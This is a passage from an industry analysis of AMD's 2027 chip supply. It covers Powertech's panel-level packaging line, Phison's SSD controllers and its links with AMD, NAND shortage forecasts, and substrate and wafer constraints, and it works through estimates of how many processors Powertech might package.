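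The publication times also suggest that the errors came from hurried reporting. 凤凰网 published ITHome's article at 14:00, about two hours after Su spoke. The Taiwanese site Newtalk published 吳's two CNA reports at 14:45 and 14:53, so ITHome most likely worked from earlier accounts. ITHome credits "several Taiwanese media" but doesn't name the outlets it used for Su's remarks. A rough transcript of a spoken exchange would explain both the missing currency and the misheard technical term, but the errors can't be traced further without the outlets' names.

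These mistakes make the sentence about Powertech less reliable, especially since "FinFET" appears in it. AMD's statement from May is much better evidence of what the two companies are doing together.

### Powertech and Phison as a pair

None of the four accounts in the table mentions Phison, so the idea that Powertech and Phison are both partners in AMD's increase doesn't come from Su's reported remarks in Taipei. It doesn't seem to come from the May announcement either, since the partners DIGITIMES highlighted then were TSMC, ASE, Powertech and several substrate makers.

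Such a pairing is more likely to appear in an article for investors. Taiwan's financial press often lists 受惠股, or "beneficiary stocks", companies whose shares might rise because of a piece of news. 蔡's article about Helios and Nvidia's competing racks is of this type. Su's visit was a natural occasion for more, because AMD's shares rose almost 4% that day, according to TechSpot. Early the next morning, 三立新聞網 ran a headline about a substrate maker that had won a large AMD order, with a target price of NT$1,700 for its shares.

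A target price is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually within about a year. SETN's October article on Powertech and AMD also gives one, NT$370. Articles like these can contain good information, including statements that a company made to analysts. But a company can appear on a list of beneficiaries without a contract with AMD. For example, if AMD sells more processors, server makers will buy more drives, and a company that makes parts for drives may gain.

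AMD has named Powertech as a partner, so Powertech's status doesn't depend on such lists. If Phison appeared on one, that would only show that somebody expects its sales to grow along with AMD's.

### Powertech's statements in late October

Three weeks after Su's visit, Powertech's third-quarter results did not change the mid-2027 date that DIGITIMES had reported in July. The source for this is SETN's article about the share price, so the date may have come from an analyst's note rather than directly from Powertech.

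An unchanged date is mildly good news. Powertech had three more months to find problems with new machines or AMD's dies, and a six-month delay would have been hard to hide from investors at a results meeting. A listed company also takes a legal risk if it gives investors a date it knows is wrong. But "mid-2027" is vague enough that the schedule could have slipped by several weeks without changing it.

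On 28 October, DIGITIMES's *力成轉型AI先進封裝「戰略夥伴」 面板級、FCBGA依序量產* (2026) described Powertech as turning itself into a "strategic partner" in AI packaging. It reported that panel-level packaging and FCBGA would enter mass production one after the other. FCBGA (flip-chip ball grid array) is a common type of package in which a die sits face down on a substrate with a grid of solder balls underneath. Server CPUs like Venice have flat contacts for a socket instead of solder balls, but mounting the silicon on the substrate is much the same.

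The order could matter for AMD because modules from the panel line still have to be mounted on substrates, probably at P12. If the panel line starts before P12 is ready, Powertech would have to mount the first modules on a smaller line or send them to another packager. Some company already mounts Venice modules on substrates, so AMD could probably arrange for another packager to do it. But that would mean shipping fragile modules between factories, and when a finished processor failed, the two packagers would have to work out which of them had caused the fault.

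## 2019 to 2026: Phison's part in memory supply and its links with AMD

Phison makes neither HBM nor DRAM, so it can't relieve the shortage of memory for AMD's GPU packages. Its public work with AMD goes back to 2019 and mostly concerns PCs. The announcements describe compatible products and joint marketing, and none mentions a contract to supply AMD.

### What an SSD controller does

A flash drive can write only to empty pages, typically of 16 kilobytes, and has to erase pages in blocks of a thousand or more. When a program changes a file, the drive's controller writes the new version to an empty page and marks the old page as out of date. A mapping table records where the current version of the data is. Each entry usually covers 4 kilobytes of data and takes up about 4 bytes, so the table for a 7.68-terabyte drive needs about 7.5 gigabytes. Fast drives keep this table in DRAM, so a DRAM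 shortage affects SSD makers too.

Sooner or later the controller has to reclaim the out-of-date pages. It chooses a block, copies any current data to another place and erases the whole block. If a share v of the block was still current, then:

total data written ÷ new data written = 1 ÷ (1 − v)

When three quarters of the block is still current, the drive writes four pages for each page of new data. This slows the drive and wears it out sooner, so a good controller looks for blocks that contain little current data.

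Flash memory needs error correction because its cells store data as electric charge, which leaks. A triple-level cell (TLC) stores three bits using eight levels of charge. A quad-level cell (QLC) stores four bits using sixteen levels, which makes it cheaper per gigabyte but easier to misread. The controller adds check bits to everything it writes. Phison (2019) lists a low-density parity-check code for its E16 controller. In this code, each check covers a small group of bits, and the controller can find wrong bits by looking for those in several failed checks. If this fails, it can reread the cells at slightly different voltages to identify the most doubtful bits.

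Every erase also damages the cells a little. If a block survives 3,000 erases and a program updates a record once a minute, erasing the same block for each update would wear it out in 50 hours. The controller prevents this by spreading writes across the drive (wear levelling). It also occasionally moves data that never changes, because the blocks holding it would otherwise use little of their lifespan.

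### Controllers and finished drives

Phison sells controllers to other companies, which combine them with flash and sell the drives under their own names. By its own count, more than one in five SSDs shipped worldwide contains Phison technology. TSMC made the E16 controller on a 28-nanometre process, according to CDRinfo. Phison's later X2 controller for data centres was made on a 12-nanometre process, according to TechPowerUp. These are old processes, so Phison isn't competing with AMD for TSMC's scarce 2-nanometre wafers.

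Phison also sells complete data-centre drives under the brand name Pascari. TechPowerUp reported when the brand appeared that the drives use NAND and DRAM chips from other manufacturers. TechRadar's *Another storage vendor wants to launch a 30.72TB SSD in 2024* pointed out that Pascari puts Phison in competition with some of its own customers.

Selling finished drives exposes Phison to flash prices much more than selling controllers does. For example, if Phison pays $1,000 for the flash in a drive that it can sell for $1,200, it keeps $200, ignoring the cost of other parts. If the price of flash rises by 50% before the sale, a competitor buying that day pays $1,500, so Phison can charge about $1,700 and keep $700. If the price falls by 20% instead, Phison can charge only about $1,000 and keeps nothing.

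In March 2026, DIGITIMES reported that, according to Phison, NAND prices had jumped 50% overnight. In May, it reported that the shortage had pushed the company to historic earnings. By then Phison held more than NT$50 billion of NAND, according to 快科技's *有钱也买不到！群联CEO潘健成：2027年存储缺货将比今年更严重* (2026). A 10% change in NAND prices changes the value of that stock by about NT$5 billion. Phison was also planning to raise US$1.18 billion to buy more.

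### Where SSDs matter in an AI server

A GPU can't run a model until the model is in its HBM. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes one terabyte. Phison's Pascari D205V holds 122.88 terabytes and reads 14.6 gigabytes per second, according to TechPowerUp, so one drive would load the model in 68 seconds. Eight drives would need less than 9 seconds if no other part of the server slowed the transfer. Loading speed matters when an operator restarts a machine or switches models, and makes no difference once the model is running.

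Training also needs drives that write quickly. A large training job can run for weeks on thousands of GPUs, and one failed part can stop it, so operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state. A checkpoint is much larger than the finished model because training keeps several numbers for each parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, a common figure, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes. GPUs may have to wait while the drives write it.

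SSDs have a newer use in storing long conversations. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, and it needs them again for every token that follows. The KV cache keeps these numbers so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. Its size is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

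In a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, each token adds 327,680 bytes to the key-value cache. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 32.8 gigabytes. The 432 gigabytes of HBM on a GPU in AMD's Helios rack would hold 13 such conversations, even with no space set aside for the model, while one D205V would hold 3,750.

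If a user comes back to the conversation after an hour, the server can read the cache from the drive in 2.2 seconds. Processing the whole conversation again would take roughly 27 million billion calculations. A GPU that does a million billion per second would need 27 seconds, about 12 times as long as reading the drive. A GPU five times as fast would need 5.4 seconds, only about two and a half times as long as reading the drive.

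Phison claims that reusing the cache can cut the wait for an answer's first token to as little as a tenth when the prompt is long (KitGuru, 2026). The example suggests that this is plausible for slower GPUs but that the gain would be smaller on the fastest ones.

The drive still can't replace HBM, because the GPU has to read a conversation's entire cache to produce each new token. This would take 2.2 seconds per token from the SSD, compared with a hundredth of a second from the HBM2E in AMD's 2021 GPU, the MI250X. The server therefore has to copy the cache back into HBM before the conversation can continue. DIGITIMES reported that Phison promotes fast SSDs as a way to overcome the limits of HBM, which is reasonable for capacity but not for speed. Moving idle conversations to flash may let each GPU serve more users, but it doesn't reduce the amount of HBM AMD needs to build each GPU.

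### The record of work with AMD

The first well-documented project was the E16, Phison's controller for PCIe 4.0. PCIe is the standard connection between a processor and its SSDs, and each generation doubles the speed. In 2019 AMD's third-generation Ryzen processors and X570 motherboards were the first PC platform with PCIe 4.0, but buyers would hardly notice the difference without faster drives. High-end drives then read about 3.4 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D's *Phison PS5016-E16 and PS5019-E19 PCIe 4.0 Client SSD Controllers*. The E16 reached 5 gigabytes per second, by Phison's figures. Its eight flash channels had a combined limit of 6.4 gigabytes per second, so they probably limited its speed more than the new connection, which could carry nearly 8.

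AMD took part in the launch. Chris Kilburn, a corporate vice president at AMD, said in Phison's announcement that the company was "delighted to be working with PHISON". Guru3D reported a rumour that AMD had invested $15 million to get the controller ready in nine months. If true, AMD paid to have a product available for its new platform, which is a closer link than marketing, but this would not show that AMD ordered drives from Phison.

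In May 2022, Phison (2022) announced a similar arrangement for PCIe 5.0, a "strategic collaboration" with AMD and Micron that combined Phison's E26 controller, Micron's memory and AMD's AM5 platform for desktop PCs. AMD manager Leah Schoeb described the benefits for gamers and media creators. The announcement contains no quantities, prices or commitments to buy.

AMD's web page *Phison Electronics accélère la validation EDA et SSD* describes how Phison, as an AMD customer, uses EPYC server processors to design chips and test SSDs. Phison's drives therefore probably work with EPYC, but that would not mean AMD has approved a particular drive for its servers.

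In mid-2024 Phison introduced aiDAPTIV+, a combination of software and SSDs that uses flash as an extra level of memory below DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Phison demos 10X faster AI inference on consumer PCs* (2026). The software sets aside part of the SSD for this and leaves the rest for ordinary files. According to Phison figures reported by KitGuru, a PC with 32 gigabytes of DRAM can run a 120-billion-parameter "mixture of experts" model that would otherwise need 96 gigabytes. Such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the others can stay on the SSD.

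Tom's Hardware lists AMD systems among those that ran aiDAPTIV+ at the CES trade show in January 2026. DIGITIMES reported at the time that Phison was working more closely with both AMD and Intel. In June, Phison announced a collaboration with Intel on the same technology, according to StorageNewsletter's *Computex 2026* (2026). AMD is therefore one of several hardware partners, and the demonstrations ran on PCs, not the servers for which AMD is trying to increase chip supply.

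| Date | Link | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | E16 controller for X570 motherboards | Compatibility and joint marketing; possibly AMD development money |
| 2022 | E26 controller for the AM5 platform | Joint marketing |
| Undated | AMD case study on Phison's use of EPYC | Phison uses AMD's processors |
| January 2026 | aiDAPTIV+ on AMD systems | Compatibility |

A Phison drive can work in an AMD server without any agreement between the two companies, because both products follow the PCIe standard. Joint marketing does need some agreement, but perhaps only to share a stage and approve each other's quotations. The table lists no supply contract. A private one could exist, since component suppliers often keep their terms secret. AMD wouldn't necessarily be the buyer, because server makers and cloud companies usually buy the SSDs. For Helios, AMD could approve certain drives and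 leave the purchase to the companies that build the rack.

Micron has published stronger evidence than Phison of work on AMD servers. It worked with AMD engineers to test its 9550 SSD on fifth-generation EPYC processors and measured 1.45 times as many database queries per hour as with an older Micron drive. There doesn't seem to be a comparable published test of a Phison drive, and none of the announcements above lists one for Helios.

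Phison's most specific reported role in an AI rack is with Nvidia, AMD's main GPU competitor. In January DIGITIMES cited market sources who said Nvidia's Rubin racks contain small Phison SSDs in their switch trays, which connect the GPUs. The drives would probably start the equipment and store its logs. Phison declined to comment. By July it was more open, and 三立新聞網's *AI改寫記憶體循環！與輝達合作 群聯潘健成給「定心丸」* (2026) reported that it had entered Nvidia's AI server supply chain.

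### Pua's warnings about NAND

In June 2026, Phison's chief executive, K.S. Pua, said he expected a worse shortage in 2027. According to 快科技's summary, he argued that companies that have bought GPUs need to earn money from them, which generates data they have to store. He had said in April that AI data was growing a hundredfold while new factories could add at most 50% to NAND capacity. He doubted that the shortage would fully end within ten years.

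The comparison exaggerates the problem. Companies can delete most of what an AI system generates, and they have more reason to do so when storage is expensive. NAND makers can also increase output without new buildings by fitting more bits on each wafer. Pua is probably right that AI needs much more flash, but if data grows a hundredfold, SSD orders need not grow as much.

In September Pua said two flash manufacturers had told him they didn't know how large the supply gap would be in 2027, according to 财联社's *群联：明年NAND Flash供应仍吃紧 AI带动的半导体需求才刚开始* (2026). This is second-hand evidence from companies that benefit from high prices.

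By November, NAND prices were flat or moving only slightly, and demand for consumer electronics was weak. Pua called this temporary and expected AI demand to rise strongly after the Lunar New Year on 6 February 2027, according to 快科技's *NAND价格僵持只是暂时！群联CEO潘健成：2027春节后需求要大爆发* (2026). Earlier in the year he had warned that buyers might be unable to get NAND at any price by the fourth quarter. Flat prices don't fit that warning very well, although prices can stay flat at a high level while some large buyers still can't get enough.

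Phison had secured more than 70% of its targeted NAND supply for 2027, according to Han (2026), in *Phison locks in 70% of its 2027 NAND supply*. That percentage depends on how much Phison hopes to sell. It's unclear whether Phison has fixed the price or only the quantity. If the price follows the market, Phison is assured of the flash but may have to pay a high price for it.

These purchases help Phison's customers, possibly including some that build servers with AMD processors. But unless the orders lead manufacturers to make more flash, they leave less for other drive makers.

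Pua has clear incentives to predict a shortage. If customers expect one, they order early and accept higher prices, and investors are more likely to support the fundraising. Phison's inventory also gains value when NAND prices rise. Pua bought 60,000 Phison shares for over NT$130 million in the first half of 2026, according to 三立新聞網. The purchase gives him another reason to be optimistic in public, but it is also some evidence that he believes what he says.

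Silicon Motion, a rival controller maker, agreed in June that the shortage could get worse in 2027, as TechNews 科技新報's *AI 吃掉八成 NAND 產能，慧榮：供應缺口 2027 年恐更嚴峻* (2026) reported. Silicon Motion's opinion deserves a little more weight than Pua's because the company earns most of its money from controllers and so gains less when flash prices rise.

TrendForce, a research firm that doesn't sell flash, was less pessimistic about the end of 2027. It expected server demand to stay strong that year but supply to grow faster, easing the shortage in the second half, according to TechNews 科技新報's *供給增速將超前需求成長，2H27 NAND Flash 緊缺壓力可望獲得紓解* (2026). It expected this supply growth partly because manufacturers were moving to better production processes.

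TrendForce's July forecast predates Pua's latest remarks, but the flat prices in November fit it fairly well. Both views could be right about the first months of 2027, when AI orders may well tighten the market again. They differ on what happens later, and TrendForce's forecast is the better guide to that period because it accounts for growing supply and TrendForce has less to gain from a shortage.

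### The memory Su was trying to secure

Published reports of Lisa Su's October remarks in Taipei about securing memory don't specify which type she meant, but her trip to South Korea suggests it was mainly HBM. She planned to meet Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip business, according to IT之家's *内存持续短缺之际，AMD CEO苏姿丰将与三星芯片部门负责人会面* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It was her second visit to Seoul in seven months. AMD and Samsung had agreed in March on the supply of next-generation HBM and other advanced memory chips.

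The March agreement may be less binding than "supply agreement" implies. According to a photo caption in *Samsung may clinch new deals* (Farooqui, 2026), Su signed a "memorandum of agreement" on HBM4 for AI GPUs. Companies often sign such a document before settling quantities and prices, which could explain why Su came back in October. The Thai news site Posttoday (2026) reported that she urged suppliers to increase production as quickly as possible.

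Samsung hopes to use its memory relationship with AMD to win orders for making AMD's processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*. This gives AMD bargaining power that Phison lacks, since Samsung would value a large order for advanced chips far more than one for SSD controllers.

Venice, AMD's server CPU, contains no HBM, but it needs at least one DRAM module on each of its 16 memory channels to reach full bandwidth. The "other advanced memory chips" in the March agreement could include DRAM for these modules, so Su's talks may also have concerned Venice servers.

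Samsung and SK Hynix also make NAND, so Su could have raised it in Seoul, but the reports of her trip don't mention it. If she secured more HBM, NAND might even become scarcer, because the more money and factory space the two manufacturers put into HBM, the less they would have for NAND. Phison and other drive makers would then have to compete harder for the remaining supply.

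## How much Powertech can add to AMD's supply in 2027

If Powertech starts on time, it might package around 175,000 processors for AMD in the second half of 2027. That would be roughly 3% of the server CPUs AMD is likely to sell that year. The actual number could be several times smaller or larger, because Powertech hasn't published a monthly schedule for 2027 or AMD's share of the line.

### What the market figures count

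DIGITIMES estimates in *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (November 2026) that 26 million high-end AI accelerators for cloud data centres will ship in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them. That is about 22.3 million chips, which leaves 3.7 million for all other packagers. The total covers GPUs and custom AI chips, so it presumably excludes server CPUs like Venice.

The DIGITIMES report projecting that ASE and its subsidiary SPIL will overtake Amkor in 2027 came out four days later. It ranks packagers by capacity, so its ranking can't be added to the 26 million or converted into a number of Venice processors.

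Powertech's two big customers therefore belong to different markets. The chips it packages for Broadcom would be among the 3.7 million accelerators that TSMC doesn't package, while its processors for AMD would compete with the output of ASE, SPIL and Amkor.

Measuring capacity in wafers allows a more direct comparison between Powertech and TSMC, and one Powertech panel has the area of 3.7 wafers. 吳 reported in July that the bank Mizuho had raised its forecast of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026 from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports supply-chain rumours of 200,000 or more in 2027. A later analysts' forecast, in 三立新聞網's *2027年晶圓、封裝還會旺？* (2026), is 220,000 by the end of the year, probably meaning 2027.

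| Line | Monthly capacity | Equivalent in 300 mm wafers |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC CoWoS, 2026 | 140,000 wafers | 140,000 |
| TSMC CoWoS, 2027 | At least 200,000 wafers | 200,000 |
| Powertech, late 2027 (assumed) | 2,000 panels | 7,400 |
| Powertech, 2028 (planned) | 5,000 panels | 18,600 |

On these figures, TSMC would add about 60,000 wafers a month over a year, eight times the assumed capacity of Powertech's line. If AMD got an eighth of that increase, it would gain as much as it would from using all of Powertech's panels. But AI accelerators get priority for CoWoS, so the new capacity may add little to the supply of Venice.

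Other packagers are also growing. ASE has 15 new plants under way, and TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand advanced packaging in Arizona, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電結盟Amkor撼動全球封測版圖？* (2026). *AI packaging race heats up* (Wang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's packaging and testing companies together planned US$14.6 billion of capital spending. Powertech's US$1.6 billion budget is about 11% of that total if both figures cover the same year.

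### AMD's November forecast

AMD reported record third-quarter results on 3 November 2026. Revenue was $13.4 billion, 45% more than a year earlier, and the company expects about $17 billion in the fourth quarter (Dina, 2026, *AMD earnings*). That would be a 27% rise in one quarter, before Powertech has started mass production for AMD, so AMD has other ways of getting more chips finished.

Su told analysts that AMD as a whole would grow by more than 80% in 2027 and that server CPU revenue would about double. Three months earlier, she had forecast server CPU growth of more than 70%. In a translated transcript in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), she says the forecast changed because customers had enlarged their plans and AMD had secured more supply. Powertech's start date didn't move earlier during those three months, so most of the extra supply probably comes from elsewhere.

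This is a firmer commitment than Su's promise in Taipei to increase supply "substantially", because investors can check it against AMD's accounts. But it is a forecast of revenue, and AMD could meet part of it by charging more per processor or selling more of the expensive models.

Judging by its accounts, AMD also seems to be buying well ahead of sales. Inventory rose to $11.5 billion, mainly to prepare for data-centre demand, and free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell by almost two thirds. Some of the inventory could be working dies waiting to be packaged, but AMD doesn't publish a breakdown.

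AMD began selling Venice in the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Server makers planned to ship their first Venice systems in the fourth quarter, and cloud companies planned to rent out Venice servers from early 2027. AMD also started shipping the MI455X GPU in volume in the third quarter. Su expected many more Helios racks in the fourth quarter, as HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro joined in.

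Powertech will therefore join about a year after the first sales of Venice. The delay matters less than it would for a phone chip, because server CPUs sell for years. Turin, the generation before Venice, came out in 2024, and Kovar reports that it still made up much of what the largest cloud companies installed in the third quarter of 2026. Most of Venice's sales should still be to come when Powertech starts.

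### An estimate for the second half of 2027

The number of working packages AMD gets from Powertech by the end of December 2027 is:

packages = panels per month × AMD's share × modules per panel × yield × months at full rate

The last term adds up partial months. For example, a line that runs at 15% of capacity in July and 25% in August produces as much over those two months as it would in 0.4 months at full capacity.

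| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels per month at full rate | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| AMD's share of the panels | One third | Half | Two thirds |
| Modules per panel | 64 | 81 | 90 |
| Yield | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| First month of mass production | October | July | July |
| Months at full rate by the end of December | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.75 |
| **Working packages for AMD** | **10,000** | **175,000** | **640,000** |

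Powertech plans to increase its capacity from 1,000 panels a month in 2026 to 5,000 in 2028. If capacity grows by the same amount each year, it will reach 3,000 panels a month in 2027, which is the high case. In the middle case, only half of the machines added that year are ready for AMD's work, and in the low case none are.

AMD's share is a guess in all three cases. Broadcom takes most of the rest, and Powertech may keep some of the line for smaller chips.

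The middle figure for modules per panel is the lower end of the earlier estimate for Venice, which assumes a module about 50 millimetres square. A 60-millimetre module would reduce the count to 64. The high figure is the top of the range TrendForce reported for Powertech's panel.

Powertech's reported trial yield was 90%, with a target of 95% for 2026. The low case uses a yield of 80% because a processor with ten dies has more ways to fail than a simple test package.

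In the middle case, the line runs at 15% of capacity in July and gains 10 percentage points a month, reaching 65% in December. In the high case, it starts at 25% in July and gains 15 points a month, reaching full capacity in December. In the low case, production is delayed until October, starts at 10% of capacity and gains 10 points a month.

The estimate also depends on AMD using the line for Venice or something of similar size. AMD has at least one other candidate, Verano, a sixth-generation EPYC processor that Su appears with in an October photograph in Dina's article.

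The high case is more than 60 times the low one, mostly because of timing. If production in the middle case started in October instead of July, with the same ramp, AMD would get about 55,000 packages instead of 175,000. A drop in yield from 90% to 80% would reduce the 175,000 by only about 19,000. If mass production slipped by six months, Powertech would add nothing in 2027.

The five assumptions are unlikely to all turn out badly or all turn out well. But a new production line is more likely to run late than early, so a result below the middle case seems more likely than one above it. The table counts packages when they are finished. If shipping and installation take another month, packages finished in December won't be in working servers until 2028, and the middle case falls to about 128,000.

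Even in the middle case, the line would produce about 47,000 good packages for AMD in December 2027, compared with the 192,000 a month estimated earlier for 2028. Most of AMD's gain from Powertech would come after 2027.

### How the estimate compares with AMD's needs

AMD doesn't publish how many server CPUs it sells, but its results allow a rough guess. It expects data-centre AI sales to overtake server CPU sales in the fourth quarter of 2026, so server CPUs must have made up at least about half of the third quarter's $8.5 billion in data-centre revenue. If server CPU sales average $4 billion a quarter over 2026, they total $16 billion for the year, and doubling that gives $32 billion in 2027. At an average price of $5,000, which is an invented figure, AMD would sell 6.4 million processors in 2027, 3.2 million more than in 2026.

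| Case | Packages from Powertech | Share of AMD's 2027 server CPUs | Share of the increase over 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 175,000 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| High | 640,000 | 10% | 20% |

These percentages would be higher if AMD sold fewer, more expensive processors. Venice is at the top of AMD's range, so Powertech's share of revenue should be larger than its share of units. The last column also assumes that every package from Powertech adds to AMD's supply, which is true only if AMD has spare dies and substrates.

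The middle case looks larger when compared with the number of CPUs that AMD's AI racks need. Kovar reports that an analyst on the November call referred to roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD data-centre deployments planned for 2027. If a Helios rack needs a quarter of a megawatt including cooling, 3 gigawatts would power 12,000 racks containing 864,000 GPUs. With one Venice CPU for every four GPUs, those racks would need 216,000 CPUs. The middle case would cover about four fifths of them, although many of the racks will be running before Powertech's first processors arrive.

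Helion, AMD's new all-CPU rack design for AI agents, holds up to 144 Venice processors. The processors in the middle case would fill about 1,200 Helion racks.

### Yield and equipment

A poor yield would hurt AMD most by delaying production. At the hypothetical prices used earlier for a large processor, panels are cheaper than wafers only if the yield is at least about 93%. At 80%, AMD would have good reason to hold back dies until Powertech fixed the problem, which would keep the line's output low for longer. The low yield and late start in the low case are therefore likely to occur together.

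Powertech also needs its machines delivered on time. TSMC's builders are working around the clock on new packaging plants, and by July equipment makers were waiting for TSMC to finish allocating its 2027 orders, according to DIGITIMES. Powertech's panel machines are often custom-made, so TSMC can't just take them, but some of the same suppliers probably build for both companies, and a supplier short of engineers will serve its largest customer first.

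The risk for 2027 depends on which machines are late. Powertech should already have enough machines for its 2026 capacity of 1,000 panels a month, and AMD could start with that capacity. Late deliveries would mainly cut the second and third thousand panels a month, which separate the middle and high cases from the low one.

### Substrates

Every Venice processor needs a substrate. Powertech can build more modules, but it buys substrates from the same few manufacturers as ASE and SPIL. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that high-end substrates were already short in 2026 and that the shortage will probably worsen in 2027 and 2028.

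Nvidia has responded by paying in advance for expansion at Ibiden in Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and Unimicron in Taiwan. It aims to raise their capacity to 2.5 times the current level within three years. That is growth of about 36% a year, while AMD wants to double its server CPU revenue in one year.

The timing doesn't help AMD much either. Unimicron's Nvidia-funded capacity at its Guangfu site in Hsinchu should start up in the second quarter of 2027, just before Powertech's panel line, but won't be in full use until mid-2028. Nvidia will presumably get most of that capacity. Nvidia is also reportedly in talks with Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB, which, with Unimicron, are the three substrate makers AMD named as partners in May.

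AMD has some protection because substrate makers don't want to depend on one customer. They are also taking orders from AMD, Intel and Broadcom, which are willing to share the risk of expansion. Wang (2026) reported in *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* that in June the three Taiwanese manufacturers could already see orders two to three years ahead and had restarted their expansion plans. If AMD reserved its substrates when it booked Powertech's panels, it should have enough for the middle case. A company that tried to buy another few hundred thousand large substrates in autumn 2027 would probably find none for sale.

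AMD can at least buy from any maker of high-end substrates, because EFB needs no special kind.

### Wafers and memory

Panels can't make up for a shortage of dies. Powertech would start about 194,000 modules for AMD in the middle case, using 1.56 million compute dies. Chips and Cheese estimates that each die measures 165 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 375. If 300 of them work, AMD needs 5,200 of TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers for Powertech in half a year, and 18,000 in the high case. These wafer counts don't include the I/O dies.

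If TSMC doesn't supply those wafers on top of what it already provides, AMD has to take the dies from its other packagers and could end up with fewer processors than before. Suppose the packaging yield is 98% on an established wafer line and 90% at Powertech. Moving 194,000 sets of dies to Powertech would then leave AMD with about 15,500 fewer finished processors. AMD would move them only if the established lines were full.

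东方财富网 lists wafers, substrates, HBM and packaging as the limits on AMD's growth. Su told analysts that demand exceeded supply and that AMD was working with its partners on all four. AMD would probably have said so if it were short of only one, so it is less likely that packaging alone is limiting its growth.

Tight supplies of DRAM and NAND could also delay orders for processors that AMD has already packaged. With one module on each of their 16 memory channels, 175,000 Venice processors need 2.8 million DRAM modules. A shortage of HBM, which the GPUs use, could reduce demand for the CPUs too, because a Helios rack without GPUs doesn't need its CPUs.

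Customers also need buildings, electricity and money. Asked about this on the call, Su said AMD had planned the 2027 deployments with its customers and knew which data centres would receive the GPUs.

### Who is first with AI chips on panels

Tsai expects Powertech to be the first to mass-produce AI products on panels, but whether it will be depends on how "AI product", "mass production" and "panel" are defined.

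ASE is Powertech's closest rival. Its chief executive, Tien Wu, said in June 2026 that ASE's first large panel-level packaging would enter mass production by the end of the year, as 吳 reported, about six months before Powertech's date. ASE has given a later date, the first half of 2027, for its 310-millimetre line. Wu may have meant the first output and the later date may be for volume orders, or the schedule may have changed.

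If ASE keeps to Wu's date, it will be the first to run a large, modern panel line. Powertech could still be the first to package an AI processor on panels if ASE begins with simpler chips, as Powertech did years ago. Panel packaging itself is not new. Powertech had an early line, and ASE had a production line for 300-millimetre panels in Kaohsiung by June 2025, according to TrendForce.

TSMC is further behind. Its panel process, CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), is a square version of CoWoS. In June 2025 TrendForce cited Taiwanese press reports of a pilot line in 2026 and mass production by 2028, with Nvidia as the likely first customer. A year later, DIGITIMES's *CoWoS與SoIC共構台積電先進封裝護城河 藉深度整合強化系統級封裝優勢* (2026) still described CoPoS as the generation after CoWoS. A pilot line makes samples, so under most definitions it wouldn't take the title from Powertech.

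| Company | Milestone | Date | What it would be first at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Powertech | Qualified a panel-based EFB interconnect | May 2026 | Approval of a bridge structure made on panels |
| ASE | Mass production on its first large panel line | End of 2026, or first half of 2027 | Running a large panel line, if Powertech's earlier line doesn't count |
| Powertech | Mass production for AMD | Mid-2027 | AI products on panels, if ASE starts with other chips |
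| TSMC | Mass production of CoPoS | By 2028 | A panel version of CoWoS |

AMD's own claim is the most likely of these to be true because it covers only EFB, which is AMD's name for its own design. Another company was unlikely to qualify a panel version of EFB sooner.

Intel offers an alternative to TSMC's fully booked packaging lines. Its EMIB process puts silicon bridges in the substrate, and substrate makers have long worked on large rectangular panels. Loosely speaking, Intel therefore had bridges on panels years before Powertech. EMIB isn't panel-level packaging in the usual sense, though, because Intel attaches the processor dies after the panel is cut into separate substrates.

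EMIB is also further along for very large chips. Intel has begun volume production of packages nine times the size of a reticle field and has qualified HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to DIGITIMES's *英特爾啟動9倍光罩封裝量產 三大記憶廠HBM認證均已到位* (2026). Powertech's equipment reportedly handles packages of up to five reticle fields. But to use EMIB, AMD would have to give work to its main competitor in CPUs. It would also have to adapt and requalify a processor designed for EFB, so the switch could hardly help in 2027.

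Other chip designers are hesitant too. In December, with CoWoS still in short supply, a senior chip executive at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was staying with TSMC and other Taiwanese suppliers and urging them to expand more aggressively, according to DIGITIMES's *CoWoS吃緊不找三星英特爾？* (2026). AWS designs its own AI chips, so it is another large buyer competing with AMD for the same Taiwanese capacity.
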